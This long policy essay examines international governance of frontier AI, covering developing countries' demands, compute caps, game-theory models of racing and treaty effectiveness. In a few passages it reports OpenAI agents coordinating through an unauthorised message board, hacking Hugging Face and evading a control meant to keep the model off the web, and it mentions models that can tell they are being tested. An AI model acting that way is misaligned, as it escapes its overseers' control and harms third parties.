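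Prompt reporting would have helped Australia, but testing before release might not have, because the break-in happened during an internal exercise at OpenAI. None of the signatories governs a country with a frontier AI company, so the US and Chinese governments would have to provide most of the protection they are asking for. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

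The fear of dependence is harder to address. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that adopts American or Chinese models risks having its data copied, its service cut off or the best versions withheld. A country that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). President Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses.

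Many poorer countries ask for access to AI. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, called for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technologies. How much these countries would gain is very uncertain. Dunya News cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, and the World Bank's view that developing countries could achieve a century of development in a decade. Both estimates assume favourable conditions, but they are hard to reconcile. Access would also do more to strengthen poorer countries than to make them less dependent. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that schemes to share AI's benefits may reproduce dependence, and that poorer countries will have to choose between two rival suppliers that use sharing to gain influence.

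Pakistan has given the clearest account of how a limit on AI could keep countries in their current ranking. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that people must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace and use restrictions to hold others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

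Governments talk about coercion less openly, perhaps because raising it means accusing a country they trade with. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told a UN debate that AI must not become "a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. He wanted the UN Charter and international law to govern AI fully. The Charter forbids states to threaten one another with force, but a threat to switch off the model that runs a country's tax office would probably not count as a threat of force. A security assurance, meaning a promise not to use a capability against a country, would have to cover such threats explicitly.

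The two-power bargain these countries fear has become more plausible since September, when the United States and China announced an incident channel that includes no other country. The MIRI draft would go much further by letting the same two governments rewrite every other party's duties. Dar said that decisions about AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping them. Consultation might satisfy Mottley's wording, but President Erdoğan of Türkiye came closer to asking for a vote when he called for a UN convention on AI.

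### A right to develop against a cap that binds everyone

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. A cap on training would restrict that right, and a lower cap would restrict it more.

The MIRI draft treaty would forbid an Indian company from building its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Indians could go on using DeepSeek-V3 itself. That is very close to what Dar calls exclusion. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would give less protection, but the company could probably match the training of almost any model from 2025, and the cap would hold it back only where it also held back American companies.

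A possible compromise is to give latecomers more time to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 let developing countries phase out ozone-destroying chemicals ten years later than rich ones. This worked partly because ozone damage depends on total emissions, so modest late emissions from poorer countries did limited harm. With AI, a single model that escaped control could cause the harm an agreement is meant to prevent, wherever it was trained. It would be safer to let latecomers build models only as capable as those the leaders already have. This would still spread powerful models more widely, but it would not create a new level of capability.

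Most countries could not afford to develop frontier AI even if an agreement preserved their right to do so. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and project $6.6 billion by 2028. India or the EU might one day spend that much, unlike Barbados, which never will. A government that will never train a frontier model could reasonably give up the right in exchange for access to what others build, which is roughly the bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. India would find that trade much less attractive, so a joint demand by developing countries may suit some of them better than others.

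Access and protection also conflict. Models with public weights are the cheapest to access, but nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find a similar problem in safety research. Some safety measures also make AI more capable, so sharing them can spread abilities with military uses. They add that safety requirements should not unduly constrain the use of AI to reduce poverty.

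Giving every country a vote also takes time. An agreement between the United States and China could in principle protect Kenya from an American or Chinese AI accident long before every UN member had agreed on a text. Kenya would get the protection its president asked for in September, but through the kind of deal that other African governments object to. Waiting for everyone would be hard to justify for someone who expects serious danger within a year or two. The two powers could still let other countries vote on matters that directly affect them, such as inspections on those countries' territory.

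### Where these countries already have a voice

Excluded countries have some bargaining power. Lamola and Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, both linked AI to their countries' minerals. Congo's cobalt probably gives it little leverage, because chips need very little cobalt and most of the supply goes into batteries. India's market gives it more. Wiaterek and Snoeij noted in 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggested it could use that position to demand better terms for other countries too.

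India also hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". Only one, the trustworthiness of AI systems, comes close to safety. At first 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later lists 91. A separate charter on spreading AI resources is voluntary, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

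The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that India's AI Impact Summit had shown how global discussions can include those countries' priorities. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the summit strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped it would give middle powers a way to shape AI. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. Since the Trump administration rejects global control of AI, its endorsement suggests that the declaration commits the United States to very little.

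The UN has set up two more permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. It reports annually and can publish shorter briefs, such as one in September that described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before hacking Hugging Face. This gave governments without their own AI experts an account that did not come from OpenAI.

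The panel's job is to summarise existing research, though, and a speaker at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance argued that countries and companies with computing power influence which risks researchers measure and which languages they test. The speaker also cited the panel's preliminary finding that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance.

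The Global Dialogue is supposed to change that by giving every government what the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, calls "an equal seat". Delegations from 163 countries came to its first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is a real improvement in attendance. But the meeting produced only a summary by its co-chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

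- AI has great promise as well as risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these measures, none of which limits frontier AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress. Before the Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. Split equally among those 118 countries, the fund would provide about $25 million each. Based on estimates by Abecassis and colleagues, the whole fund would have bought the hardware for one leading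 AI computing cluster in 2025.

The Security Council can make binding decisions, and on 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dar and Wagner both made their case there. But the United States and China can veto the Council's resolutions, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Global Dialogue next meets in May 2027.

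### China's offer of open models

China is offering these countries something more tangible. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan is a founding member. Roytburg reports that China presented the organization to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Open models are also part of China's appeal.

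For a country worried about dependence, this is a good offer. Its engineers can adapt a downloaded model to local languages, and no foreign company can switch it off. But the country has no right to the next model. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading countries to push to end open releases as the models become more dangerous. There is also no sign so far that joining China's organisation gives Pakistan any say over what Chinese developers train.

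China has its own reasons for making the offer. Xi wants the United States to loosen its chip export controls, and Roytburg reads Dar's warning against "instruments of denial of technology" partly as a criticism of those controls. Dar may well be sincere, since Pakistan would worry about being denied technology even if China had no stake in the issue.

This diplomacy gives China a reason, in addition to its commercial one, to resist a safety agreement that would stop its companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. If China accepted such a rule, it would be withdrawing much of what it has offered its partners, and Pakistan would see China helping to restrict access.

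### Building a frontier model together

Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries outside the two leaders build frontier models jointly. Their plan is for "bridge powers", their term for countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Members would share a few central facilities, divide the costs and get guaranteed access to the models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the blueprint in November 2025. Its 29 authors include Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government.

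The blueprint puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent, a third of China's share and a fifteenth of the United States'. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had about 1.08 million. Europe plans to narrow the gap by 2027 with five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, for a total of at least half a million. The American total will also have grown by then.

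Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left those countries long ago. A partnership would have to persuade a French researcher at an American company, for example, to move. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible AI could do that.

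The main weakness is that the partnership would still depend on the United States for chips. According to the paper's own notes, getting enough computing power in practice means buying American chips, and the European plans assume American companies will keep selling them. A project meant to free its members from foreign pressure could therefore stall if the US government stopped the sales. Members would need a large parallel investment to make their own advanced chips.

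Money is nearly as serious a problem. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to its AI computing sites. The blueprint projects that a single leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, and some of the other forecasts it cites are much higher. Announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate project alone was more than $100 billion a year. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less, and that a partnership could specialise in reliability, which hospitals and banks need. This is a reasonable argument for building good models, but a weaker one for expecting them to match the best American models.

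A partnership somewhat behind the frontier might still improve its members' position in negotiations, since the United States and China would have more reason to want their consent to a limit. But the partnership would also add another developer to the race. If it got close enough to the frontier, its members would go from being excluded countries to being potential holdouts, and a cap as low as MIRI's would forbid their project unless they won an exemption.

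The blueprint offers less to countries such as Congo, which have little computing power to contribute. They might gain another supplier, so a single foreign government could not easily cut them off, but they would still be using technology designed elsewhere.

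## Whether promises hold under competition

Countries without frontier AI would have to rely on promises from companies and governments that compete with one another. Game theory can suggest when competitors keep such promises, and AI companies have made enough promises since 2023 to have a track record.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to hold back or race before seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units, and the same payoffs apply to its rival. The payoffs match those in the earlier example of two companies slowing down, except that each developer now gets 1 instead of 2 when both race.

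| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

As in that example, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In a single round, both therefore race and get 1 each. A promise to hold back doesn't change this, because there is no penalty for breaking it.

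Real developers face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Holding back for good is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Racing now brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good when *w* is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls when the rival retaliates.

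A company that expects to be in business next year, and cares about next year's profits nearly as much as this year's, would easily meet the one-third threshold. With these numbers, two competitors could keep a promise for years without a court or an inspector, as long as each could see afterwards what the other had done.

The result depends heavily on the prize, though. Suppose that a lone racer gains 10 and the contest then ends, perhaps because it has built a superintelligence and nobody else can compete. The others then have no later rounds in which to retaliate. Holding back is still worth 3/(1 − *w*), which reaches 10 only when *w* is at least 0.7. For a prize of 30, *w* would have to be at least 0.9. Developers who think the race is nearly over will also put less weight on later rounds. A developer that sees a 40 percent chance of the contest ending before the next round cannot have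 a *w* above 0.6, so it would cheat for a prize of 10. Promises between AI developers may therefore be weakest when the technology is most dangerous.

Checks can deter cheating even when the parties are impatient. In a single round with the prize still at 10, suppose the rival has a chance *d* of noticing the cheating early enough to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth *d* + 10(1 − *d*) on average, so holding back is at least as good when *d* is at least 7/9, or about 78 percent. The required chance of detection is one in three with the original prize of 4, and 98 percent with a prize of 100. Whether inspectors could get near these figures depends on the means of detection, but anyone who expects superintelligence to be worth almost everything should want nearly perfect checks.

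### When the danger is shared

Now suppose that a side racing alone might lose control of what it builds, and that this risk cuts its payoff from 4 to 2, with the rest of the table unchanged. Each side now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable.

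The choice between them depends on trust. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. It should hold back if *p* is at least a half. In this version, even a promise with no penalty for breaking it is useful, because a developer that believes its rival's promise has no wish to break its own. Statements like the employees' petition could then do more than in the first game.

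So a lot depends on which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* rejects the case for racing, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first table. It argues that racing is riskier for the racer than supporters assume, that the prize may be smaller, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that danger alone will not stop the race, however large the catastrophe, because the fear of coming second can still lead competitors to race. The table shows how this could happen. Suppose that a racing rival exposes everyone to a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 5 on average, whether or not a second developer joins in. The right-hand column becomes −5 for holding back and −4 for racing, so racing is still better by 1. Danger deters a developer only if holding back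 makes the disaster less likely.

A promise to stop might hold under competition if the rival responds to restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance carries some risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival that had stopped would not be worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

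If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by stopping alone and disaster is eventually certain. With faster but imperfect detection, both firms do stop, but they may stop late because each would prefer the other to stop first.

The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival of being a fanatic who never stops. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium leads to disaster. When it is moderate, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster. In this case, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to go first. Only much faster detection makes immediate stopping stable again.

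Stopping need not be permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms choose their speed from day to day while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with safety both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)*k*,

where *h* is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development, and *k* is the yearly rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced. If racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, pacing is better for both once the risk reaches 5 percent a year.

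Both firms would gain from pacing, but they may still race. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and racing would remain one even if safety research were almost as fast as AI development. At high enough risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. This result is more hopeful than that of *Strategic Preemption*, and the main reason seems to be that the firms can observe and respond to each other. When they can hide new models until release, a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often have internal models that are ahead of their public ones.

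### What the simple game leaves out

The table treats the two developers as equals, but American companies lead Chinese ones by several months. It also includes only two developers. If five each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five kept it would be 59 percent.

Permanent retaliation is also a crude threat. It hurts the developer that carries it out, which might prefer to forgive, and if a developer mistook an innocent data centre for a secret training run, the two would race forever even though neither had cheated. A more forgiving rule would let cooperation survive mistakes, but it would also punish cheating less. The payoffs include only the developers' own gains and losses. Fudenberg and Koh's firms likewise lose only their own profits in a disaster, so a firm that cared about everyone else would find restraint easier than their results suggest.

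Competitors that race must also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams in which each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Capability is random, between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

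Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team at safety level *s* cuts its safety slightly, its better chance of winning is worth *se*/*μ* per unit of safety given up, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 1/*n* per unit, where *n* is the number of teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth and face an 80 percent chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety.

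In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting two such teams at full enmity see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing more usually helps. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they cannot reward each other's restraint, and they learn how close the race is rather than whether a rival has slowed down. An inspector who could confirm that a developer was keeping to a limit, without revealing how capable its models were, would let rivals see each other's restraint without showing them how close the race was.

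### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they kept any of these commitments.

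Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and discussed the rest with their co-authors to settle them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

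Protecting model weights went worst, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 companies scored nothing at all. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for this in one place, but only 17 fits the company scores it describes.)

These scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't say so would get zero, even though there are decent security reasons for not saying so. The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, and Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

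Companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them anyway, which is roughly what the single-round game predicts. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had properly empowered their trust and safety teams.

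It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's business, and include something like a public report after six months.

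Governments including China's signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but it contains no limit that anyone could break. At the same summit, four AI developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, a promise that outsiders could check. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

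*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, credits the Bletchley summit with starting to build consensus among governments. That is fair, but the consensus was unsteady. China declined to sign the governments' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul, then signed the one after that, in Paris.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The companies' own pledge at Seoul in May 2024 was more demanding. Sixteen companies signed it and four more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes.

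Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By May 2025, twelve companies had a framework. The number was the same six months later, and eight of the twenty signatories still lacked the framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The table combines that count with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

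| Safety framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Published after Seoul, by May 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Nothing by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

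Nine companies published a framework after promising to, which is a better result than the single-round game would lead one to expect. Writing a document is cheap, however, and a company that does not publish one is easy to spot. The defaulters were mostly not at the frontier, so their silence mattered less than it would have from Google or OpenAI. But all three Chinese signatories are among them, which is bad news for anyone who hoped that company pledges could stand in for a deal with China. (Seventeen Chinese developers did make a similar set of commitments among themselves in 2024, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines".)

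In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, which they acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or establish later whether it had kept its word.

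One remedy is for companies to hire a third party to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and names Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as having committed to them by May 2025.

The promise to stop matters most, but a company can avoid keeping it because each company sets its own thresholds and can raise one as it gets close. In terms of the game, each developer decides for itself what counts as racing, so it will seldom conclude that it has raced.

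### Anthropic takes back a promise

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, went further than most later ones. It committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment, and by June it was offering to stop only if others verifiably stopped too.

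Anthropic's promise to hold back whatever others do lasted 29 months, and the table at the start of this section helps explain why it changed. A company that makes such a promise agrees to accept a payoff of 0 while its rival gets 4. It can keep the promise only if it cares about more than winning, or if the promise is never tested.

Nobody could have stopped Anthropic from changing its policy, because the company could amend the document that contained the promise. The penalty was a loss of reputation, and critics such as the Center for AI Safety still held the decision against the company in November. But the loss cannot have been crippling. Basu reports that in September a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

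Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, which is better than keeping it in writing and ignoring it. It also delayed a training run in November though no promise required it to, so a company can drop a commitment and still show some restraint. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic also signed. Signatories promised not to develop an unacceptably risky model, and the pledge makes no exception for competition.

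If the company that talks most about safety gave up its strongest promise after two and a half years of competition, a rival or a foreign government would be unwise to count on a less worried company keeping such a promise for longer.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

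1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

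The companies also agreed to meet regularly to settle standards and best practices. They face no penalty for ignoring any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open turning its measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI had internal controls before the Hugging Face break-in, and its model got past the one meant to keep it off the web. The outside auditors and board committees are probably the more useful additions, because people who did not build a control are more likely to report that it has failed.

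The accord does not ask anyone to slow down, so its signatories have little reason to break it, but keeping it would also do little to end the race. It might still help with a later limit, because outside auditors could one day provide the detection required in the calculation with 7/9. They would not do so at present, since under the accord they report to a committee of the company's own board. A rival could not use an audit to check whether OpenAI was keeping a promise unless OpenAI chose to publish it.

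### Do treaties do better?

Company pledges may be too weak, but the record of treaties is not very encouraging either. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, which was the first to combine the statistical evidence on treaties across every field.

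Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They kept 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and 82 of these gave enough detail to combine. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an effect by its margin of uncertainty.

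Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

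The review also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement made a detectable difference, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, describes an enforcement mechanism as one that allows a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific consequence, such as financial sanctions or expulsion.

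The review's findings fit the game quite well. In the game, detection kept developers honest only because a developer that noticed cheating went back to racing. If it had noticed and done nothing, the cheater would have kept its payoff of 10. The findings are also evidence against the hope that audits and published reports alone will restrain AI developers, although most of the treaties in the review cover subjects very different from AI.

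One reason for caution about these results is that countries choose which treaties to join, so those that join may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the treaty. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, took 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies and tested whether membership of the world trade system appeared to affect outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection to it. They found a statistically significant effect on 34 percent of those outcomes, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent at the usual threshold. The good record of trade treaties may therefore partly reflect the kind of country that signs them.

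The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding a penalty to another treaty would do less than the comparison suggests, and might only persuade the governments most likely to cheat to stay out.

The review also left out agreements between just two countries, such as the Cold War limits on American and Soviet missiles, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. An average can also hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Z-statistics grow with both the size of a study and the size of an effect, so they are better at showing whether a treaty had an effect than how large it was.

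Even with those doubts, it would be rash to expect an AI treaty to work if breaching it had no consequences. But it is hard to find a consequence that the United States or China would feel. No court can fine either of them against its will, and if one resumed racing to punish the other, both would suffer. Trade treaties may be a better guide, since Poirier says they worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, possibly because a country can answer a breach by withdrawing something the other side values, such as access to its market. An AI agreement that gave each side something it would hate to lose might hold for the same reason.

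The review also finds, with less certainty, that treaties negotiated among a few countries seem to have done more than those negotiated among many, and Poirier puts the favourable number at fewer than about five. This supports starting with the United States and China, an approach that many excluded countries fear.

Studies found that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, and none when they came into legal force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, by attracting attention and creating contacts. Another possible explanation is that governments sign once they have already decided to change. If Hoffman and Poirier are right, talks on limiting frontier AI could do some good well before a treaty took effect, which would matter a great deal to anyone who expects the dangerous period to begin within a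 year or two.

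## What to limit, and when to lift the limit

Parties must agree on what counts as a violation before they can detect one. An agreement on frontier AI could limit the computation used to train a model, the model's measured abilities, particular dangerous uses, or the automation of AI research.

| What the agreement limits | What someone has to count | Who can count it | What makes it go out of date |
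|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | FLOP in each training run | The developer; outsiders roughly, from its chips | Better training methods |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests | The developer, and evaluators it lets in | Models that outgrow the tests or can tell they are being tested |
| Dangerous uses ("red lines") | Forbidden acts, such as making a biological weapon | Victims, intelligence agencies, companies that host the model | New dangers that nobody listed |
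| Automation of AI research | Work or computation that goes into improving AI | Mostly the developer | Changes in how companies do research |

Computation is the easiest of these to measure, and research automation is probably the closest to what now worries AI companies.

### How a compute cap loses force

Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so Scher and colleagues think outsiders could check whether developers comply with a limit on it. A developer can also estimate how much computation a run will take before starting it, so a compute cap can stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it, whereas a limit on test scores usually applies only once the model exists.

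But computation is only a proxy for ability, and as training methods improve, a fixed cap allows more capable models. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate underlying the MIRI draft. After one year, a training run at the cap would match one that used three times as much computation at the start, and after two years, nine times as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the MIRI cap. At this rate, a developer could lawfully train an equally capable model about 18 months after the agreement began. To prevent that, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

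A factor of three may be too low for 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic judged that its progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast. If better methods explained all of that speed-up, two years of gains would arrive in one, and the yearly factor would be nine. After two years, the computation allowed under the cap would achieve what would have taken 81 times as much at the start. These figures are probably too high, because some of the speed-up presumably came from using more computation.

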